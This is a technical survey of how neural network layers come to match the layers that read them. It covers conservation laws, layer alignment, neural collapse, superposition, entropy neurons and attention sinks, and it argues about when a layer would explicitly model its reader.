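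### Weight decay, large steps and adaptive optimizers

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ adds $-\lambda w$ to the rate of $w$ and $-\lambda a$ to the rate of $a$. The difference between the squares then shrinks exponentially:

$$a(t)^2-w(t)^2=e^{-2\lambda t}\left(a(0)^2-w(0)^2\right).$$

With the step size of 0.001 and the decay coefficient of 0.01 used earlier, the difference between the squared weights halves about every 35,000 steps. In the example where $a$ starts at 1.5, long training with weight decay would bring both weights to just under 1. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that such conservation laws generally carry over to training with weight decay once one corrects for the shrinkage.

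Real steps have a finite size. In the two-weight network, one step of size $\eta$ on a single example multiplies the difference by $1-\eta^2\Delta^2x^2$, so moderately large steps also reduce it. For the neuron with the row (2, −1), a step of 0.1 reduces the difference from 3.75 to about 2.71, because the column changes so much. A step of 0.001 changes the difference by only 0.0001. In other networks the difference can also grow. Marcotte and colleagues bounded the error for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples, and found that it scales with the square of the step size. Kunin and colleagues derived corrected equations that allow for finite steps, weight decay and small batches, and tested them on VGG-16, an image classifier. The individual weights moved erratically, but the squared lengths for whole channels followed smooth curves.

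Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which is often used to train transformers, scale each weight's step separately. Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether each weight increases or decreases. In the two-weight network, this conserves the difference between the weights' sizes, $|w|-|a|$, instead of the difference between their squares. For larger two-layer linear networks and for attention layers, their numerical search found no conserved quantity. Adam may still produce well-matched layers, but these conservation laws don't guarantee it.

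The laws also connect fewer weights in a network with a residual stream. A residual block (a group of layers that adds its output to the stream) has the same conservation laws as it would without the stream, but Marcotte and colleagues prove that in convolutional residual networks no such law ties the last weights of one block to the first weights of the next. The same is probably true of transformers, for the same reason. If layer 10 doubled its output, layer 11 couldn't compensate by halving its input weights, because it also uses them to read what the other layers wrote. Exact balance therefore connects the two halves of a single MLP, but any match between one transformer layer and the next must have another cause.

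### Matching directions

Equal lengths don't guarantee a good fit, since a layer could write in directions that have no effect on the next layer. To compare directions, we can split each layer's table of weights into modes. Each mode takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength, and writes the result along one direction of the output. For the strongest mode of layer $k$, call the input direction $v_k$ and the output direction $u_k$ (in linear algebra, these are the leading singular vectors). The weights are aligned when $u_k$ coincides with $v_{k+1}$, the direction to which the next layer responds most.

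Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that training produces this alignment in one setting. A linear network of any depth learns to sort examples into two classes that a flat boundary can separate. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the weights grow forever. As they grow, each layer's strongest mode comes to dominate all its others, and $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ come to lie along the same line. Under gradient flow, the squared cosine of the angle between them satisfies

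$$\langle v_{k+1},u_k\rangle^2\;\ge\;1-\frac{K}{\lVert W_{k+1}\rVert_2^2},$$

where $K$ depends only on the starting weights and $\lVert W_{k+1}\rVert_2$ is the strength of the reader's strongest mode. If $K$ is 2 and this strength is 10, the squared cosine is at least 0.98, which puts the two directions within about 8 degrees of each other.

The proof uses the matrix law, by which $W_{k+1}^{\top}W_{k+1}$ and $W_kW_k^{\top}$ always differ by the same matrix. As the weights grow, this difference becomes small relative to the two products, which are then nearly equal, so the directions the next layer responds to are the directions layer $k$ writes in. The last layer has a single output and therefore a single mode, and because of the near-equality, every layer below it also ends up with essentially one mode. Ji and Telgarsky point out that the layers then don't "waste norm" on components that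 would disappear when later layers multiply them.

The result requires that the network start out no worse than one that always outputs zero, which excludes the stalemate between two weights of opposite sign. It also holds for ordinary gradient descent, but only if the steps shrink as the weights grow. For squared error, *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) shows that layers that start aligned stay aligned if the data meet certain conditions. Gradient descent then changes only the strengths of the modes. The update to a mode's strength in one layer is multiplied by the product of its strengths in all the other layers, so the strength doesn't change if any other layer fails to transmit the mode.

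Ji and Telgarsky also tried a nonlinear network, AlexNet, on CIFAR-10. For each of the last three layers, they divided the strength of the strongest mode by the overall size of the weights. The ratios were much larger than the smallest possible values, which they describe as a reduced form of alignment. This is weak evidence that adjacent layers match, because a random table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights already has a ratio about twice the minimum. The ratio also measures only how far one mode dominates a layer and doesn't compare that mode's direction with anything in the next layer.

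### The last layer of a classifier

Nonlinear classifiers show a more striking match. Their last layer has one row of weights per class, and it scores each class by multiplying that row by $h$, the representation from the layer below. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that, late in training, the representations of all images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean. They named this neural collapse. One part of it, self-duality, is that each class mean, minus the average of all the class means, comes to point in the same direction as the last layer's row for that class.

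The gradients suggest why the weights come to match. Suppose an image with representation $h$ shows a cat, and the network gives the class "cat" probability $p_{\text{cat}}$. The final layer has a row of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$. With the usual classification loss, a gradient step changes the cat row by a multiple of $(1-p_{\text{cat}})\,h$, which moves it towards $h$. The same loss pushes $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{cat}}-\sum_k p_k w_k$, towards the cat row and away from the probability-weighted average of all the rows. Over many images, the cat row and the representations of cats converge on a shared direction, and weight decay gradually removes what remains of the rows' random starting values.

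When a collapsed network is given a picture of a cat, its second-to-last layer outputs a copy of the last layer's row of weights for "cat", up to scaling and an offset. Of all the results on matching, this comes closest to an activation that represents something about the last layer, but the network doesn't use it that way. The last layer multiplies the vector by its rows and gets a high score for "cat", and a quite different vector would work as well if its products with the rows were the same. The vector also changes with the animal in the picture while the last layer's weights stay the same, so it represents the class of the image.

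### Six relations in the hidden layers

Neural collapse concerns the end of a classifier. The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed, applies to any fully connected layer. For a layer with weights $W$, it states that

$$W^{\top}W\;\propto\;\mathbb E\left[\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}\right],$$

where $\nabla f$ is the list of sensitivities of the network's output $f$ at the layer's input, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The left side describes which directions in its input the layer responds to, and the right side describes which of those directions affect the final output. If an input neuron has no influence on the output, for example, its weights should be zero.

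The relation is partly automatic because $W$ appears on both sides. Backpropagation computes the sensitivities at the layer's input as $W^\top$ times those at its weighted totals. The two sides are proportional exactly when the network's output is equally sensitive to the weighted totals in every direction the layer can move them. The ansatz is therefore a claim about how the layer's output suits the rest of the network.

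*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. Suppose a network multiplies one of its several outputs by 10 and the loss divides it by 10 again. Each setting of the weights gives the same loss as before, but the right side of the ansatz changes, so the relation can't hold for both versions. The paper avoids this problem by using the gradient of the loss instead of the sensitivity of the output.

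Their own proposal, the Canonical Representation Hypothesis, extends this to six relations. Let $h_a$ be a layer's representation, $W$ the reader's weights, and $h_b=Wh_a$ the reader's totals before any nonlinear function. $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the averages of $h_ah_a^{\top}$ and $h_bh_b^{\top}$ over the data, which record the directions in which the representation is large. $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the same averages for the gradient of the loss. The hypothesis is that after training all of the following hold:

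| Aligned quantities | Before the reader's weights | After the reader's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and gradient | $H_a\propto G_a$ | $H_b\propto G_b$ |
| Representation and weights | $H_a\propto W^{\top}W$ | $H_b\propto WW^{\top}$ |
| Gradient and weights | $G_a\propto W^{\top}W$ | $G_b\propto WW^{\top}$ |

The relation $H_a\propto W^{\top}W$ most directly expresses how a layer matches the next one, because it means the layer's output is strongest in the directions to which the next layer responds most. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if a classifier fits its training data perfectly and its loss gradients are spread evenly over the outputs, the six relations hold at the last layer if and only if neural collapse occurs.

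The general proof depends on finite training steps and weight decay, which break the conservation laws. A training step on one example shifts that example's $h_b$ along its gradient. Over many steps, these shifts spread the representation in directions where gradients are large, at a rate proportional to $G_b$, while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to $H_b$. Once training has settled, the spreading and shrinking must cancel, so $H_b$ is proportional to $G_b$. The proof assumes that representations have about the same length on every example, that gradients do too, and that the weights and the products $WW^{\top}$ and $W^{\top}W$ have stopped changing on average.

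Ziyin and colleagues normalised the activations and gradients and subtracted their means, then measured each relation as a correlation between the entries of two tables, where 1 means perfectly proportional. In ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations in the last two fully connected layers passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In six-layer fully connected networks, all six relations held strongly when weight decay was strong. When it was weak, the best-preserved relations were $G_a\propto W^{\top}W$ and $H_b\propto WW^{\top}$. Their theory predicts that $H_a\propto W^{\top}W$ is among the weaker relations when weight decay is weak, so the direct match between a layer's output and the next layer's weights depends on the training settings.

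They also trained a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters on web text and compared representations with gradients at the output of each attention head. The alignment was clearly stronger than the 0.14 they obtained for random tables of similar rank. But the spreads of representations and gradients along individual directions were proportional only from the third layer on. In the second layer, the size of the representation grew roughly as the square of the size of the gradient, and in the first layer roughly as its cube. They predict such power laws for networks in which only some of the six relations hold.

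The proof shows why the relations break. If both the weights and their products have stopped changing on average, the updates can't vary at all, and training on small random batches never reaches that state. The problem is worse in early layers, where the updates still point in many directions. In the experiments, deeper layers matched better, and when one layer was almost perfectly aligned, so were all the layers after it. Stronger weight decay always improved the match. Larger batches improved it in later layers but worsened it in earlier ones. The convolutional layers of a ResNet matched less well than its fully connected layers.

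When all six relations hold exactly, the next layer's weights only rotate the representation within the directions they use, so the layer neither discards nor emphasises anything. A perfect match is a sign that earlier layers have already done the useful selection, which may be why it is more common near the output.

### How a feature and its reader grow together

The Canonical Representation Hypothesis describes the end of training. Dandi and colleagues analyse the beginning, and they start from the paired updates to a neuron's row and column. If the weights are still tiny, a smooth activation function is almost a straight line over the range the neuron uses. The updates for neuron $j$ then take nearly the same form as in a linear network (without constants for the slope and the layer's width):

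$$\dot w_j\approx C_\ell^{\top}\omega_j,\qquad \dot\omega_j\approx C_\ell\,w_j .$$

The same table $C_\ell$ drives both. Because the network's output is still close to zero, the error $\Delta$ is close to the correct answer $y$, so $C_\ell$ is approximately $\mathbb E[y\,g^{\ell+1}z_{\ell-1}^{\top}]$. Dandi and colleagues call it the cross-layer correlation matrix. Each of its modes pairs a feature (a direction $v$ in the layer below) with a response (a direction $u$ in the sensitivities above). A mode is strong if the product of its feature and response correlates with the correct answer over the training examples.

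Now let $p$ be the amount of $v$ in the neuron's row and $q$ the amount of $u$ in its column. Their sum grows exponentially at a rate set by the mode's strength $s$, and their difference shrinks at the same rate:

$$p+q\;\propto\;e^{st},\qquad p-q\;\propto\;e^{-st}.$$

Suppose $s$ is 1, $p$ starts at 0.001 and $q$ starts at zero. At time 3, $p$ is 0.01007 and $q$ is 0.01002. The column contained none of the response at the start, and now contains almost exactly as much of it as the row contains of the feature. The difference $p^2-q^2$ is one millionth at both times, as the conservation law requires, but by time 3 it is only about 1% of either square.

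This happens in every neuron of the layer, each with its own starting values, so neurons whose rows contain more of the feature have columns that contain more of the response. Strong modes grow much faster than weak ones, so a few pairs soon dominate. For example, Dandi and colleagues suggest that a lower layer's cue for fur could pair with a higher layer's response to eyes or ears. If the two together predict the label, even if neither does alone, training strengthens the neurons that detect fur and their connections that amplify the response to eyes or ears.

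The theorem assumes that training changes only one row and its column, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights at once. It also assumes that the starting weights are vanishingly small, and smaller still in each higher layer. The result covers only the period in which the row and column remain small, and it excludes activation functions with a kink at zero, such as the common one that sets negative totals to zero. It therefore explains how a match begins but doesn't guarantee that it lasts. For linear networks with one hidden layer, Saxe and colleagues had already described the whole course of training under special conditions on the data. There, the row and column stop growing when the product of their strengths reaches the strength of the correlation in the data.

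The rival "rainbow" model of Guth and colleagues treats layers as more independent. In this model, each layer consists of random features with a learned pattern of emphasis, and the weights of different layers are unrelated except for a rotation that adapts each layer to the one below. Dandi and colleagues argue that joint training also links layers neuron by neuron, because the column of weights leaving a neuron comes to depend on the row of weights entering it.

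### Features that only joint training finds

The cross-layer table also shows why a layer that learns in isolation can fail to learn useful features. Suppose the correct answer is $Z\times S$, where $Z$ and $S$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average product of $S$ and the answer is zero, so a layer that learns only from correlations with the answer won't learn $S$. But if a higher layer's sensitivity is proportional to $Z$, the lower layer's updates depend on the average of answer × $Z$ × $S$, which is 1.

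Dandi and colleagues applied this principle to the task mentioned earlier, on which their bottom-up method fails. In this "deep staircase", the input is 100 random numbers, and the answer depends on 16 quadratic features of it. Six are visible in simple correlations with the answer. The other ten affect the answer only through a sign that multiplies a quantity computed from the visible six, and their correlations with the answer cancel, even if the answer is transformed first. The bottom-up method found only the visible features, while the corrected method, BackLoFi, found all 16. In ordinary networks trained by gradient descent, training all layers together had the same advantage over training one layer at a time. BackLoFi needed more data to find the hidden features than the visible ones. Dandi and colleagues estimate about a million examples compared with 100,000, based on a scaling argument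 they haven't fully proved.

On a two-class CIFAR-10 task, telling animals from vehicles, a fully connected network with random features had a test error of 13.9% with 50,000 training images. The bottom-up method reduced this to 12.3%, BackLoFi to 11.1%, and gradient descent to 9.5%. In a convolutional network, BackLoFi trained on 5,000 images came within 0.15 percentage points of the bottom-up method trained on 50,000. Dandi and colleagues chose the settings by their error on the test images, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. On the largest training sets, they also stopped gradient descent while it was still improving, which understates its lead.

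BackLoFi trains the hidden layers without gradient steps. It calculates the strongest pairs of features and responses and writes them directly into the weights on either side of a layer. One version replaces the exact sensitivities with a few scores per example, one for each pair, and was about as accurate as using the exact sensitivities. In this task, a small summary of the upper layers' responses was enough to improve the lower layers.

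Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already described a similar process, called backward feature correction, in which higher layers refine the features of lower ones when all of them train together. Dandi and colleagues consider it the closest precursor to their work and describe their own effect as narrower. Backward feature correction might turn a mostly correct feature, such as $x_1+0.1x_2$, into the $x_1$ that the task needs. In the deep staircase, the lower layer has no version of the hidden features to refine until the upper layer's response makes them detectable. In both cases, the upper layers determine which features of the input the lower layer computes.

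### Why a close match needs no model

None of these derivations assumes that an activation represents anything about the next layer. They use only products of activations, sensitivities, weights and errors, along with weight decay and the noise from random batches. The matching occurs even in a network with two weights, which is too small to also contain a description of either weight.

The row and the column also adapt to each other, and in the last layer of a classifier, the activations and the reader's weights move towards each other. If a close match showed that a layer models its reader, it would equally show that the reader models the layer.

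A layer whose weights match the next layer's could also contain an explicit model of that layer. Most of these results concern weights or averages over many examples, and a network could satisfy all six of Ziyin and colleagues' relations while some of its neurons also predict what the next layer will do. Showing that such neurons exist would take different evidence, because training can produce a close match without them.

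## Representations shaped by the operation that reads them

Most of the results on matching weights concern readers that only multiply and add. Readers in real networks also set negative totals to zero, rescale whole vectors, or divide a fixed amount of attention among tokens. Researchers have found several cases in which a layer's output works well only because one of these operations follows. The layers in these cases are good candidates for layers that model their readers.

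### Two features in one number

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer neurons than features and then recover the list. The smallest case has two features and one neuron. If the weights into the neuron are 1 and −1, its activation is $h=x_1-x_2$. The reader multiplies $h$ by the same two weights, which gives $(h,-h)$. A linear reader outputs both numbers unchanged, while a ReLU reader sets the negative one to zero.

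| Input | Activation $h$ | Linear reader | ReLU reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only the first feature is active, the linear reader outputs a false −1 for the second, and the ReLU removes this error. When both features are active, they cancel, and each reader gives the same output as if neither were active.

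Whether this is a good way to store two features depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and the loss is the squared error. If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs the average, $p$, for the second, the expected loss is $p(1-p)$. If it stores both, the expected loss is $2p^2$ with a ReLU reader, which makes errors only on the input (1, 1). With a linear reader, the expected loss is $2p(1-p)$, even if the reader adds the best possible constants to its outputs.

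| Chance that a feature is active | Store one feature | Store both, linear reader | Store both, ReLU reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a ReLU reader, storing both features is better whenever $p$ is below one third, and for rare features it is far better. With a linear reader it costs twice as much as storing one, however rare the features are, because an error occurs whenever either feature is active. (Weights of about 0.71 and −0.71 would bring the linear reader level with storing one feature, but no weights do better than that.)

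The formulas for the loss show what the ReLU changes. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the weights with which the middle layer stores features $i$ and $j$. When only feature $i$ is active, at a value of 1, its interference with feature $j$ adds

$$(W_j\cdot W_i)^2\quad\text{(linear)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i)^2\quad\text{(ReLU)}$$

to the loss, without the constants. With weights of 1 and −1 the product is −1, so the linear reader pays a penalty of 1 and the ReLU reader pays nothing. During training, the ReLU's slope is zero for a negative total, so this interference sends no error signal back to the weights that cause it.

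Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained the same network with and without its final ReLU to test the ReLU's effect. With five neurons and 20 features of decreasing importance, the linear version stored the five most important features, however rarely features were active. The ReLU version did the same when features were always active, but stored more of them as they became rarer, at first in opposite pairs like 1 and −1. A network with two features and one neuron switched abruptly from storing one feature to storing both, as their calculation predicted. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes a partial phase, in which some features overlap while others are lost, from a full phase, in which the network represents them all.

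The toy model makes the reading layer use the storing layer's weights, so their weights match by design. Training finds a way of storing features that suits the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Neurons that change confidence

In many language models, only two operations come between the last MLP layer and the scores. The final normalization, called LayerNorm in GPT-2, subtracts the average of a token's vector from each entry, then divides the resulting vector by its standard deviation, which is proportional to that vector's length. The output matrix then turns the normalized vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and larger differences between scores give a more confident prediction.

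A neuron can therefore lower the model's confidence without favouring any token. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and a neuron adds 4 in a perpendicular direction that the output matrix ignores. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so after normalization the part that affects the scores is only 60% as long as it would have been. A gap of 4 between the top two tokens' scores shrinks to 2.4. In a choice between those two, the top token stays ahead, but its probability falls from 98% to 92%.

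Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons work this way. They call these entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the probabilities are. GPT-2 Small has vectors with 768 dimensions, and the strengths of its output matrix's modes drop almost to zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have very little effect on the scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions, yet their outgoing weights are unusually large. Since weight decay shrinks weights that don't help, these neurons had to be lowering the loss in some way other than through their direct effect on the scores.

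Stolfo and colleagues ran a causal test to separate a neuron's effect through the final normalization from its direct effect. They fixed the neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens, then repeated this with the normalization's divisor held at its original value. In GPT-2 Small, the two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons the effect was much smaller with the divisor held fixed. Normalization accounted for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

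Entropy neurons also depend on the weights of the output matrix that reads them, because they need directions that have almost no effect on the scores. Pythia 160M had more of these directions when trained with dropout (randomly switching off activations during training) than without it. Some of the space that entropy neurons write in may therefore be a side effect of how the model was trained.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by removing normalization from GPT-2 models. They replaced its divisors with fixed numbers, one at a time, and trained the models further after each change. The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium still stood out as the strongest entropy neurons, but fixing their activations no longer affected the loss. The model also became more confident. The entropy of its predictions fell from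 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues note that the loss of the entropy neurons' effect probably doesn't explain all of this change. Further training with normalization left in place also weakened that effect but didn't eliminate it.

Other work has narrowed the claim. Large outgoing weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in versions of a model from before and after assistant training, so these neurons can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

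### Large values and idle attention heads

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token up to and including it. Softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information, called values, from the tokens in proportion to these weights. Because the weights must add up to 1, the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink.

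In many models this token also has a few enormous activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four in LLaMA2-7B, out of about 40,000 activations in a short text. They occur in two fixed dimensions of the residual stream, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,600 and the median of all activations is 0.2. The enormous activations appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

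Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that one early MLP amplifies very strongly. The MLP's output grows as the square of its input. In the models they tested, over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations in first position, but rarely did so elsewhere. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks write almost the same values with the opposite sign, which removes them before the output.

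In between, normalization makes these values useful to attention heads. In LLaMA2-7B, the two large entries on the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507. Normalization rescales the vector by its length. This reduces the two large entries to about 55 and −33, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. The vector now contains almost nothing except two constants, whatever the token was, so its key is nearly the same in every text. A head can learn queries that match this key when nothing else matches better.

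Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the massive activations do by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower values are better.

| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect on performance. Performance therefore depends on the large values, but not on their small variations from text to text. The heads also copy almost the same values from these tokens everywhere, so attending to a sink adds roughly a constant to the stream. In another test, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every head in a GPT-2 model an extra trainable key and value that belonged to no token. The trained model performed as well as the ordinary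 one and had no massive activations.

Setting massive activations to zero doesn't break every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Perplexity rose from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no clear way to predict which models would break. Replacing the activations with their averages was harmless in almost every case. They also found that adding extra keys and values to attention doesn't eliminate massive activations in every architecture.

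In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations and attention sinks both appear suddenly around layer 2, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) concludes that massive activations are a critical precursor to the sink. To test whether one requires the other, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalization. The sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token.

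| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| None, with each entry squashed separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Changing the normalization almost eliminated the large activations but left the sinks. In the last of these models, the first token still served as a sink, but by some other means. Baroni and colleagues found that after normalization was removed from GPT-2, the first token's vector no longer grew to several times the length of the others, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which weakening the gradient along the path through the values suppressed massive activations,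 but the sinks persisted.

Whether sinks form depends on what the attention head can do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models in which each head's output passes through a gate that can switch the head off. When the gate depended on the current token's representation, both the sinks and the massive activations disappeared, with little effect on perplexity. When it depended only on fixed information, such as the token's position, the sinks remained. This supports the idea that ordinary heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing on some inputs. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, sinks also bias some heads towards nearby tokens.

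### What the activations stand for

These experiments show that the next operation shapes what a layer learns to write. Without the ReLU, the toy network doesn't store extra features, and with a suitable gate on attention, early layers don't write massive values. But these differences arise through training, so they don't show whether any activation represents the operation that reads it. That depends on what the activation varies with and what the network uses it for.

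The toy network has only one activation to examine, $x_1-x_2$, which represents the features. An engineer could guess from the weights 1 and −1 that a ReLU follows, but no activation contains that information.

Massive activations are a more interesting candidate because they hardly vary with the input. An activation that represented a fixed fact about the reader, such as that attention weights must add up to 1, would also be constant. But nothing in the network uses massive activations as information about attention. Heads use them as a key that is easy to match. Some heads treat the token as a sink and others don't, depending on their own query and key weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as "implicit parameters". The GPT-2 experiment with extra keys and values supports this description, because a few trainable weights served the same function there.

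Entropy neurons are the hardest case, since their activations do vary with the input and they seem to act when the output would otherwise be too confident. This resembles the first section's example of a layer that weakens its output when the next layer is about to overcorrect. Stolfo and colleagues studied one of these neurons in GPT-2 Small by giving the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. The model became very confident during the repeat, and the neuron's activation changed substantially. Capping the activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

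The neuron gets its signal from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Disabling three of them brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first copy of the text. This suggests that the neuron responds to a signal from earlier layers that text is repeating. It doesn't seem to detect whether the prediction is about to be wrong, because it also lowers confidence in correct predictions, which makes them slightly worse. We can't tell from this experiment whether it responds to repetition or to high confidence, since the two rise together. If it responded to confidence, it would be tracking something close to the model's output.

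Even then, the neuron would lack a quantity that a model of the next operation should include, the length of the vector it adds to. How much the neuron lowers confidence depends on this length. Adding 4 to a vector of length 3 shrinks the scores to 60%, but adding 4 to a vector of length 12 shrinks them only to 95%. The last MLP layer has its own normalization, which divides out the length before the neuron reads the stream. The neuron could recover the length only indirectly, for example from a component of the stream whose original size never changes, and Stolfo and colleagues' explanation doesn't require it to. It can lower confidence usefully on average because training has set the size of its outgoing weights to suit the lengths that usually occur.

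## When an explicit model of the next layer would lower the loss

Training can fit any layer to the next layer in advance, as it does with entropy neurons. After training, the next layer applies the same weights to every input, so a layer's own weights can store the right response to each input without storing a description of the next layer.

### The fixed-reader argument

Call the vector that a layer passes on its message $m$, and let $R$ be the reader together with everything above it, so that the network's output is $R(m)$. If the layer receives $z$, the best message it can send is

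$$m^*(z)=\arg\min_m\ \mathbb E\left[\mathrm{loss}(R(m),y)\mid z\right],$$

where the average runs over the correct answers $y$ that can go with $z$. An engineer who designed the layer by hand would need to know $R$ to work out this function. The layer needs only weights that turn $z$ into $m^*(z)$. Since $R$ is the same for every $z$, the best message depends on $z$ alone, and no activation has to represent $R$. Gradient descent does the engineer's work during training, when the sensitivities supply the necessary information about $R$.

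In a transformer, the next layer also takes in the vectors of other tokens. The layer before it could benefit from predicting those vectors, but that would be predicting the text rather than how the next layer works.

The argument concerns only what the best message depends on. A layer with few neurons might be unable to compute $m^*(z)$ exactly, and a model of the next layer could conceivably help it approximate $m^*(z)$ with less computation.

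### A reader that multiplies by $k$

Suppose a layer receives $x$ and sends a message to the next layer, which multiplies it by a number $k$. The output should equal $x$. Let $x$ be 1 and the loss be half the squared error.

| Reader | What the layer sees | Best message | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ is always −1 | $x$ | $-x$ | 0 |
| $k$ is +1 or −1 at random | $x$ and $k$ | $kx$ | 0 |
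| $k$ is +1 or −1 at random | $x$ only | 0 | 0.5 |

When $k$ is always −1, a single weight of −1 solves the problem, and an activation that represented $k$ would add nothing. When $k$ varies and the layer has access to it, the layer has to combine $x$ with something that represents $k$. An activation that carries $k$ meets the first section's definition of an explicit model because it represents what the reader will do and the layer uses it to choose the message. When the layer doesn't have access to $k$, a message $m$ produces an average loss of $\tfrac12(m^2+1)$, which is lowest at $m = 0$.

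The value of knowing the reader depends on how much the reader varies. If the layer knows only the probabilities of the different values of $k$, its best message and expected loss are

$$m^*=\frac{\mathbb E[k]}{\mathbb E[k^2]}\,x,\qquad \text{loss}=\frac{x^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(k)}{\mathbb E[k^2]}.$$

If $k$ is never zero, a layer that is given $k$ can bring the loss to zero, so the loss that remains without $k$ is the most that a model of the next layer could remove. That loss is zero when $k$ doesn't vary, only about 0.006 when $k$ is 0.8 or 1 with equal probability, and 0.18 when $k$ is 1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the rest.

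An imperfect model can also lower the loss. Suppose $k$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the layer has a cue that gives the correct sign 90% of the time. The layer's best message is then $0.8x$ times the sign the cue gives, which reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.18.

A layer can handle a varying reader without modeling it. If the layer can send two numbers, it can send $x$ and $-x$, and each version of the reader can use the one it needs. The loss is then zero even though the layer has no information about which version will read its output. In Wu and colleagues' sine task, the transformer had a similar solution. It stored a sine at every position, before it had any information about whether a later switch would require it. An explicit model of a varying reader is therefore most useful when the layer can determine which version will read its output and the stream has too little room for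 the values that all the versions need.

### Passing on the reader's output

A layer could in principle compute its output by testing several candidates on an internal copy of the next layer and sending the one that works best. This might lower the loss if the best output were hard to compute directly from the input.

A full copy of the next MLP would use every neuron in a layer of the same size, and the layer would need further computation to compare the candidates. Each MLP has only one nonlinear step between its input and output, so it can't run a copy of the next one and then act on the result. Several layers together could, but they would have to use most of their capacity to do it.

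Even if a layer had the capacity to model the next layer, it could put that capacity to better use. Suppose the next layer adds $r(z)$ to the residual stream and the earlier layer can compute $r(z)$ itself. The earlier layer could then add $r(z)$ to the stream, where all later layers can read it. Because training adjusts both layers, the next layer's neurons could learn to compute something else.

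This redundancy argument is weaker for rough forecasts. A layer needs far fewer resources for one neuron that is active whenever the next layer is about to make a large correction than for computing the whole correction, and it could use that neuron to scale down its own output. But if the next layer is fixed, its large corrections depend on the input, so the neuron would have to detect the kinds of text that cause them. It would then be hard to say whether the neuron represented the text or the next layer's response. The redundancy argument also fails if an engineer trains new layers beneath a frozen network, because the frozen layers can't stop doing work that the new layers already do, but the argument about a fixed next layer still applies.

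### The good regulator theorem

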